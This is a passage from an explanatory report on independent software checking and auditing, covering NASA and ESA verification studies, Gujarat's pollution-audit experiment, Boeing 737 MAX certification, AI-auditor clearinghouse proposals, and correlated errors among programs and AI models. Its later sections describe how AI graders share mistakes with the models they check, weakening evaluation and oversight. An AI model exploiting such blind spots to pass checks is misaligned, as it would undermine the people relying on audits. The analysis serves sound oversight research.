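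- 80 led to a change in the software or a proposal for one.
- 20 questioned the developer's tests, and the developer either ran the missing test or explained how an existing one covered the point.
- 64 needed no change, often because the software was right and its description was incomplete.

About two in five of the serious reports did not uncover a fault. The developer still had to spend time answering them, although some of the resulting discussions led to clearer documents.

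Among the 80 changes, Zelkowitz and Rus counted 13 possible defects that could have endangered a mission. The checkers found five of the most severe ones after the developer had finished its own tests and formally released the software to NASA. This is the most direct evidence that outsiders catch dangerous faults a good developer misses. The checkers also raised 10 issues of the two highest grades about code from releases that predated the outside checking.

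Across ten releases of the flight software, the developer logged 886 defects before release and 209 afterwards, while the checkers raised 24 serious issues before release and 27 afterwards. The checkers added about three issues for every 100 defects the developer found before release, and about 13 for every 100 it found afterwards. The comparison is rough because some of the checkers' issues turned out not to be defects. But it suggests that a careful developer finds the great majority of faults itself, and that a checker matters most for the few that get through. Neither set of records includes the faults that both sides missed, and an experiment by Knight and Leveson with separately written programs suggests there may be more of those than would occur by chance.

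Shuttle software written before the outside checking began in 1988 flew with nine errors of the highest severity. Software written since then has flown with only one, which was in a part of the program that did not run.

Independent checking may not account for the whole improvement. Each release changed only about 6% of the core software, so by the 1990s most of the code had been through years of use and correction. The developer's own methods may also have improved, as Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge, and errors in newer software had had less time to come to light when the study ended. The share of defects found early, whoever found them, rose from 71% for the first of the ten releases to 87% for the last. The rise was uneven, with the share reaching 92% for the fifth release and falling to 77% for the seventh.

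By the late 1990s the checking cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year, about 3% of what NASA spent on developing and assuring the software. If it had cost $3 million in each of the 11 years, NASA would have paid about $400,000 for each of the 80 changes, or about $2.5 million for each of the 13 possible defects that could have endangered a mission. That is expensive for a software correction but cheap compared with losing a Shuttle. The checking was therefore worth the money if even one of the 13 would otherwise have caused an accident, but nobody can say whether one would have.

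### Gaps in the tests of European spacecraft

A checker can also look for faults in the developer's tests. The European Space Agency's development process lets developers validate their own work, which saves money. For critical systems, the agency makes up for this by having an outside team review the tests. The reviewers trace each test back to the requirements, check that the procedures are complete and correct, and read the logs of tests the developer has already run.

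Silva and Lopes, in *Independent Test Verification*, report on reviews of this kind for 11 aerospace systems. The developers all had more than ten years of experience with safety-critical software. The reviewers went through 1,403 test procedures, some with up to 50 steps, in about 2,300 hours. They raised 535 issues and rated 117 of them as major, about one for every 20 hours of work. More than 75% of the issues were accepted as valid.

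Two problems appeared in all 11 systems. Some requirements had no test, and nobody had explained why. Other requirements described complicated behaviour, and the tests exercised only part of it. A developer whose tests have gaps like these can still truthfully report that its software passed every test.

Two systems accounted for 74 of the 117 major issues, while two others, one of which had 831 requirements, had none. All the developers had mature processes, so a purchaser could not easily have predicted which systems had the worst gaps. Reviews of functional tests, which check the software against its requirements, found more critical problems than reviews of tests on small pieces of code.

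These numbers are not counts of software faults. A developer who fills a gap in the tests may find that the software worked all along, and an issue could be rated "major" because important information was missing. Silva and Lopes also had no comparison group, and they worked for Critical Software, a Portuguese company that carries out such reviews. Even so, the gaps were in tests that experienced developers had written and, in many cases, already run.

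### NASA's return of 83 to 1

In a report for 2006, NASA's independent checking facility put the benefit of its work that year at $1.6 billion, nearly 10% of the agency's budget. It claimed a return of 83 to 1 on the $19 million it had spent on checking staff. Laurent Bossavit, a critic of weak evidence in software engineering, reconstructed the calculation in *Rocket science and big money*.

NASA began with a count of 2,239 severe issues that its checkers had found. It then weighted each issue by how much more the repair would have cost if the fault had stayed hidden until the software was in use. For faults in requirements the weight was 200. The checkers had found 490 such issues on the Shuttle and 304 on science missions, so requirements contributed (490 + 304) × 200 = 158,800. Issues from later phases had lower weights and brought the total to 186,505. NASA divided this by the number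 of issues:

186,505 ÷ 2,239 ≈ 83

Multiplying 83 by the $19 million budget gives the $1.6 billion.

About 85% of the total comes from the assumption that every requirements fault would have gone unnoticed until the software was in use. Bossavit tried assuming instead that the developers would have caught each fault one phase later. By NASA's own weights, a requirements fault costs 200 times as much to repair in the field as it does to repair at once, and a design fault costs 40 times as much. A requirements fault left until the design phase therefore costs only 200 ÷ 40 = 5 times as much to repair. Doing the same calculation for every phase brings the overall ratio below 3 to 1. Bossavit claims only that the result depends heavily on which assumption is used, not that the second is more accurate.

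The Shuttle records suggest that NASA's assumption was far too generous. The developer logged 886 defects before release without the checkers' help, so it would surely have caught some of the faults the checkers found. But some of those faults might have escaped everyone, so assuming they would all have been caught one phase later is too pessimistic. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, but nobody has the data to say where.

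A second flaw is more basic. The 83 compares the cost of a late repair with the cost of an early repair, and the cost of checking appears nowhere in it. A return on checking has to include what the checking cost. Let *R* be the ratio of late to early repair costs, *f* the average cost of an early repair, and *d* the average cost of finding a fault. Each fault then saves (*R* − 1) × *f*, and

return = ((*R* − 1) × *f* − *d*) ÷ *d*

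NASA did not report *f*. Dividing $19 million by 2,239 issues gives about $8,500 for *d*, which is too low because the issues had built up over several years and the $19 million covers only one. If an early repair costs $1,000, each dollar spent on checking earns a profit of about $8.60 when *R* is 83 and loses about 76 cents when *R* is 3. The same checking could therefore be an excellent investment or a poor one, depending on two numbers that NASA assumed or left out.

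The weight of 200 is doubtful. Neal and colleagues cite an estimate by the software economist Barry Boehm that a requirements fault costs 100 times as much to fix in the field. Page used a rule of thumb that the cost roughly doubles with each phase, which gives a factor of 16 to 32. Page also had measurements from the four Goddard projects, where an error cost seven to ten times as much to correct in use as during coding. These measurements leave out the two earliest phases, so they do not test the 200 directly, but they make such a steep rise look unlikely for small projects.

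In *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, a set of consultant's slides about NASA's programme, Hunt (2012) notes that most studies of the subject assume the faults found would otherwise have reached users. Hunt also cites a 2008 NASA study that found returns on investment ranging from 1.5 to 12 and no common way of calculating them.

Hunt's own break-even calculation has the same weakness. Hunt assumes that checking costs 30% as much as development, and that fixing a fault in the field costs 100 times as much as writing a line of code. Checking then pays for itself if it catches at least three faults per 1,000 lines that would otherwise have reached users. Hunt assumes that software normally reaches users with seven to ten, so checking appears to pay for itself easily. But if the developers' tests would have caught the same faults at a tenth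 of the cost of fixing them in the field, the break-even point rises to 30 faults per 1,000 lines, and checking loses money. It would also have lost money at Goddard, where only about 0.5 to 0.6 errors per 1,000 lines were found in use. Hunt still concludes that checking is worth the cost, but mainly for safety.

### Early warnings, reliability and cost

The evidence is strongest for faults in requirements. Arthur's experiment, the Shuttle update and Page's trial all suggest that independent checkers help detect faults early. Page's finding carries particular weight because almost all the trial's other results were unfavorable to the checkers, and Page had little reason to flatter them. It also fits the usual argument for having someone with a fresh viewpoint check the work.

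It is much less clear whether the finished software is more reliable. Arthur and colleagues found an improvement, and the Shuttle's record got better after the checkers arrived, but Page found no gain. The results may differ because of the stakes and the size of the effort. NASA's Shuttle contractor followed the same program for more than a decade, while at Goddard the equivalent of one person looked at each new ground system for a little over a year. But with so few projects, chance could also explain much of the difference.

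A purchaser should not count on checking to pay for itself. A 1981 study by Radatz, which Arthur and Nance cite in support of checking, estimated that savings elsewhere recover only 20% to 28% of the checkers' cost if they start when coding begins, but 92% to 180% if they start with the requirements. Starting earlier is therefore more likely to recover the cost, though the developers at Goddard had checkers from the design stage and still overran.

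These comparisons are all more than 20 years old. Programmers now have automatic tools that catch many simple coding errors, so checkers probably have fewer of those left to find. The tools help less with a requirement that is clearly written but wrong.

Zelkowitz and Rus called quantitative studies of independent checking "quite rare", and they could do theirs only because both the developer and the checkers had kept dated records of what they found. A purchaser who wants to know whether its own checker is worth the fee needs both sets of records, because the checker's list alone would make the checking look successful even if the developer had found the same faults first.

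## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

The software studies compared projects with and without outside checkers, but none varied who hired the checker. Economists have tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 factories, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator.

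### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

Under the old system, plants could shop for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on the result, despite strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

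The researchers randomly moved about half the plants to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
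- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The colleges also took unannounced readings at some plants still under the old system, which showed how honest the ordinary auditors were. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

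The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but some continued. Under it, 39% of the soot and dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

The improvement can't be explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system, because Duflo and colleagues also found it when they compared each firm with itself. Nine auditing firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new system.

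About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the drop at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influence it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

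Nearly all of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

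The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. Repeat readings do little if auditors must please plants to get rehired, and without repeat readings an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Weaker evidence suggests that two of the changes mattered on their own. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old system.

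Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so officials can't steer a friendly auditor to a plant. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. The audited company can apparently pay as long as it controls neither the choice of auditor nor the amount. This version differs from the one in the experiment, so the 80% figure may not apply.

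### How far the result carries over to software

The checker's incentive is the part most likely to carry over to AI. A checker that hopes for another contract from the company it checks has a reason to be lenient, whether it measures soot or reads code. Duflo and colleagues believe this problem exists in every market for outside audits, though they caution that the effects they measured may not apply elsewhere.

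Rechecking is harder to copy for software. A second team with the same equipment can measure the soot in a chimney ten days later and tell whether the first team's figure was right. Two competent software checkers can study the same program and honestly find different faults, so a purchaser can't fairly cut a checker's pay for every mismatch. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman that could help. An employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. A purchaser could similarly plant known defects in a copy of the software and count how many the checker finds. This would expose a checker who barely looked, but it would test only for the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant.

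Gujarat's auditors also cheated by making up numbers, whereas a software checker can please a developer without writing anything false. It can agree to a narrow scope, spend its time on the safest components or give a serious defect a mild rating. A second checker who repeated part of the work would catch the mild rating but might miss the narrow scope, because it would probably receive the same instructions.

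Finally, checkers need more time to get to know software than an industrial plant. An auditor can measure a plant's emissions in a day, while NASA's checkers start by building their own understanding of a mission. Randomly reassigning checkers every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where getting to know the client takes a lot of work.

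### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Aviation is a closer match to software checking, though it is a single case and not an experiment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. These authorized representatives check whether a design meets the FAA's rules, and the manufacturer pays their salaries. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's engineers, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

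That work included the plans covering new flight control software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

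The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, traces what Boeing's employees knew and what they told the FAA:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
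- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015, an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016, one raised concerns about false sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing didn't properly address these concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA.
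- In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing mentioned it at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but gave it little emphasis, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The officials lacked the information that would have led them to examine it more closely.

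In this case, one of the manufacturer's own staff, acting for the regulator, spotted the weaknesses that later contributed to both crashes, but that knowledge stayed inside the company. This differs from the usual worry about such staff, which is that they will overlook what their colleagues overlooked. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. People under pressure may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

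The committee concluded that not all of the representatives' failures to pass on information violated FAA rules or guidance. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure that its staff were independent enough. A purchaser who asks only whether a vendor followed the proper procedure could therefore get a truthful yes even if the product is dangerous.

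Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including information about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a decision on a critical design feature. The law also forbids managers to interfere with the representatives' work and gives the FAA the power to approve new representatives.

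These changes directly address what went wrong over MCAS, but the manufacturer still selects and pays the representatives, who therefore still lack financial independence. Two months after Congress acted, the inspector general wrote that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Two of the audit's 14 recommendations are still open, including one on how to assess new technology in an updated version of an old aircraft.

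Moving all the work to government employees might not have been enough either, because a separate employer protects a checker only if it is willing to act on what the checker finds. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the aircraft's recertification after the crashes.

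### An independent checker with too little money

NASA's checking programme has the formal independence that Boeing's representatives lacked, but it can't help projects it never examines. NASA's inspector general found that the agency had not assessed all the projects that might need independent checking, according to an audit summary reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003). NASA had never given the checkers a complete list of its software projects, so they tried to compile one by calling NASA's centres and searching mission websites, and still missed some. NASA had also left the checking requirement out of its contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of NASA's robotic spacecraft.

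One overlooked project was a $72 million laboratory for the International Space Station. When the auditors asked about it, the checking facility told the project's manager to assess whether it needed independent checking, and the project's own managers concluded that it did. A checker of AI models would face a similar problem if it learned only about the models a developer chose to mention.

By 2014 the problem was a lack of funding. NASA had selected 17 projects for checking that year but could pay for only 13, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). The other four were three Earth-observing missions and a communications satellite, according to the press release reprinted in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*.

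A surprisingly large share of the budget went on the checkers' building. Congress had told NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million for a facility. The university's research corporation was supposed to own it and pay for its upkeep, but NASA agreed to cover the upkeep and paid about $82.8 million over 20 years. In 2010 NASA spent $993,000 replacing the roof, though it didn't own the building. A third of the programme's $37.5 million cost in 2013 went on facilities and administration.

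These overheads made the programme more vulnerable to cuts. NASA planned to cut the total budget by 21%, from $39.1 million in 2014 to $31 million in 2018. Because the overheads would hardly change, spending on the checking itself would fall by 29%, from $25.5 million to $18 million.

The inspector general also found that NASA's process for granting waivers to unfunded projects did not explicitly require them to document why they were accepting the extra risk. It recommended recording this in the agency's risk database, where safety specialists would see it. None of this shows that a mission failed because it went unchecked. But a purchaser told that a vendor has an independent checking programme should ask which systems it covered this year and which it left out.

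### Pooled fees, assigned auditors and an overseer for AI

Brundage and colleagues say that AI developers usually arrange outside assessments through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers, and that people wait for a period before moving between jobs at AI companies and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit.

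The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) offers a more specific plan, similar to the one in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee their work. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. The clearinghouse, not the developer, would assign an auditor to each audit.

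The scheme's weakness is that developers choose whether to join. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and one that has joined can threaten to leave. If a few large companies supply most of the money, that threat could influence how the clearinghouse treats them. Even a legal duty may not bring everyone in. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, yet each year about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted none. The researchers also saw signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits. Large purchasers could help by refusing to buy from developers outside the scheme. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter rules in areas such as health and defence.

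Both proposals include accreditation. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers of certification, with separate endorsements for specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards.

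Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does little about lenient ones unless someone checks their work. Gujarat's old system certified auditors, limited repeat engagements and could expel cheats, yet false reports were still common. The regulator distrusted the audits so much that its staff reviewed them mainly as a formality. An overseer of AI auditors would need the money and access to repeat some of their tests. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this when they ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality.

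The 2002 law that created the accounting board reformed financial auditing but still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this requirement. The clearinghouse would go further than the accounting model by taking the choice away from the audited company.

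The clearinghouse would have to protect its independence too. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. This is one reason it prefers private auditors under government oversight to government testers. But the same influence could affect a federal clearinghouse, and an official who wanted a product released quickly could assign it a lenient auditor. Assigning qualified auditors at random, as Gujarat's software does, would make this harder.

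Neither proposal has been through a trial like Gujarat's. *Frontier AI Auditing* has some authors who also work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in how this market develops.

### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have reasonable grounds for wanting to pick their own checkers. One reason is that few organisations can assess the most capable AI models, and a random draw could send a computer security specialist to judge claims about medical advice. A clearinghouse could reduce this problem by drawing only from auditors with the right speciality. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single organisation has all the skills an audit needs.

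Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A thorough audit can require access to a model's internal workings, its training process and the developer's security arrangements, and a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. A developer should therefore be able to veto an auditor for stated reasons, such as poor security or work for a rival, but this doesn't justify letting the developer choose freely. Someone would have to limit the number of vetoes, because a developer that could reject nine auditors out of ten would in effect be choosing the tenth. As another protection, Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

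Speed matters because AI products change often. A developer can book a familiar checker before a release, while a clearinghouse might need weeks to find one, who would then have to learn the system. Assigning the same checker for several years would avoid most of the delay. However, Duflo and colleagues cite research arguing that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so a long assignment would save time but lose some independence.

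Defenders of free choice can also argue that if there are only a few well-known checkers, each has a valuable reputation to lose by approving a dangerous system. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, and they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

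A purchaser could hire a checker without waiting for a clearinghouse. It could ask the vendor which checkers meet the vendor's security requirements, choose one, pay a fixed fee and hire someone else to repeat part of the work. That would be expensive for a small hospital, though several hospitals buying the same product could share the cost. The purchaser's own managers may also want a quick approval. The Shuttle office that cut its team of checkers was part of NASA, the customer, so the checking budget is safer with someone who isn't responsible for meeting the delivery date.

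## Can a developer and an independent checker miss the same faults?

A checker can have its own employer, its own budget and good reason to be strict, and still overlook the same faults as the developer. Separating the organisations makes it easier for the checker to report a fault, but not to notice one. A confusing requirement can confuse careful readers in both organisations.

A developer and a checker who each miss one fault in ten will together let through one in a hundred only if their misses are statistically independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to miss a fault that the developer missed than any other. Software engineers argued about a very similar assumption in the 1980s.

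### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is accepted. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate, thought it might produce highly reliable software even from versions that had not gone through verification and validation testing. The method depended on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

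Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for a small program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

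The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so students copying from their neighbours can't explain them. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be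 harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

Avizienis and three former students criticized the experiment's programming as casual and its testing as inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed far less often than those in the one UCLA experiment with comparable figures, though they conceded that UCLA might have used harder test cases. The critics also pointed to a later UCLA study in which few faults were identical. But nobody had tested whether the programs in that study failed independently, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

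The best evidence in the reply is a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part. The failures in that experiment were not independent either. This largely settles the dispute for small programs written by students, but Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result extended to other programs.

Knight and Leveson's reply also cites a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. For example, a tester who forgets about the 180-degree angle won't write a test for it.

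A second attempt can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some of these trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, used a model to explain why programs written separately can fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to checkers that miss faults.

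Let *t* be the chance that a checker misses a particular fault. It is low for an obvious slip and high for a requirement that nobody thought to write. Suppose that two checkers with similar training and methods work without any contact. For any one fault, the chance that both miss it is *t* × *t*. Averaged over all faults, this becomes

E[*t*²] = (E[*t*])² + Var(*t*)

where E means the average and Var(*t*) is the variance, a measure of how much *t* differs from fault to fault. The first term on the right is the answer that simple multiplication gives. The variance can't be negative, so simple multiplication is always too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find.

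For example, suppose a program has 1,000 faults, of which 900 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each checker has a 2% chance of missing any given easy fault and an 82% chance of missing any given hard one. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10.

| Similar checkers | Easy faults missed by all | Hard faults missed by all | Total | Total if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
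| One | 18 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 0.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 10 |
| Three | 0.0 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 1 |

The true rate for two checkers is therefore about 0.068, nearly seven times the rate expected if their misses were independent. The first checker finds almost all the easy faults, so the remaining faults are mostly hard, and the second checker misses about two-thirds of them. A third checker of the same kind would find only about 12 more faults.

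Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. For checkers who use two methods, A and B, the chance that both miss a fault is on average

E[*t*ₐ*t*ᵦ] = E[*t*ₐ] × E[*t*ᵦ] + Cov(*t*ₐ, *t*ᵦ)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if faults that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second checker in the example also misses 10% of faults on average, but finds a different 100 faults hard. Only about four of the 1,000 faults would get past both checkers, fewer than the ten expected if their misses were independent.

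A purchaser will rarely know the covariance, but mixing methods is still a good bet. The square of *t*ₐ − *t*ᵦ can't be negative, and it follows that

E[*t*ₐ*t*ᵦ] ≤ (E[*t*ₐ²] + E[*t*ᵦ²]) ÷ 2

If two checks by method A would leave as many faults as two checks by method B, one check by each will never leave more than that. If one method is much weaker, using the better one twice may still leave fewer faults than using both.

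Littlewood, Popov and colleagues illustrate this with a trial on railway signalling software. Psychologists planted eight faults in each of two programs and trained students either to read the code or to test how the program behaved. On average, the 27 code readers in the results missed 43% of the faults and the 36 testers missed 48%, but the two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of code readers missed, while 78% of code readers missed another that only 19% of testers missed.

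From these figures, the researchers estimated that two code readers would miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. The mixed pair's estimate is slightly better than the 20.6% expected if the reader and tester missed faults independently. However, the advantage came entirely from one of the two programs, and 16 planted faults are too few to show how often this would happen in practice.

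### Errors that AI models share

Checkers can now use AI models to write tests, read code and grade answers, so it matters whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models as the programmers. They used 23 models to write the interceptor program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. One common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages,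 written with different companies' tools, often failed on exactly the same cases.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for N-version programming. However, more than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting is very good at correcting for one unusually bad program but helps much less when many programs share a mistake.

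Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models even when both are wrong. The agreement is greater for related models and for more accurate ones, so using better models may not make their errors more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

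Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell exactly together. For human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

These results are a problem for anyone who uses AI models to grade another model's answers. A common precaution is to use a panel of graders from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 3,000 questions about how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

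effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. On one of the three sets of questions, *r* was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel barely beat its best member on that set and did worse than its best member on the other two. The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody can tell which grader is best without first collecting human answers. When all nine graders agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, which is more worrying for checkers. Kohli chose questions on which people often disagree, so the rate could be lower for clearer ones. But the panel was again worth only two votes on a different task, choosing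 the better of two responses.

A grader that resembles the model under test is likely to score it too highly. If both make the same error about a drug's maximum dose, the grader will mark a dangerous draft as correct. Kohli also cites a proof that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half. A hospital that would need 2,000 human-checked drafts without an AI grader would still need at least 1,000 with such a grader.

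### One flawed test for everyone

When a vendor and a checker use the same public benchmark, they share its flaws. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source software and runs automatic tests to check its fixes. It is called "Verified" because programmers screened the problems for OpenAI in 2024. Yet in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

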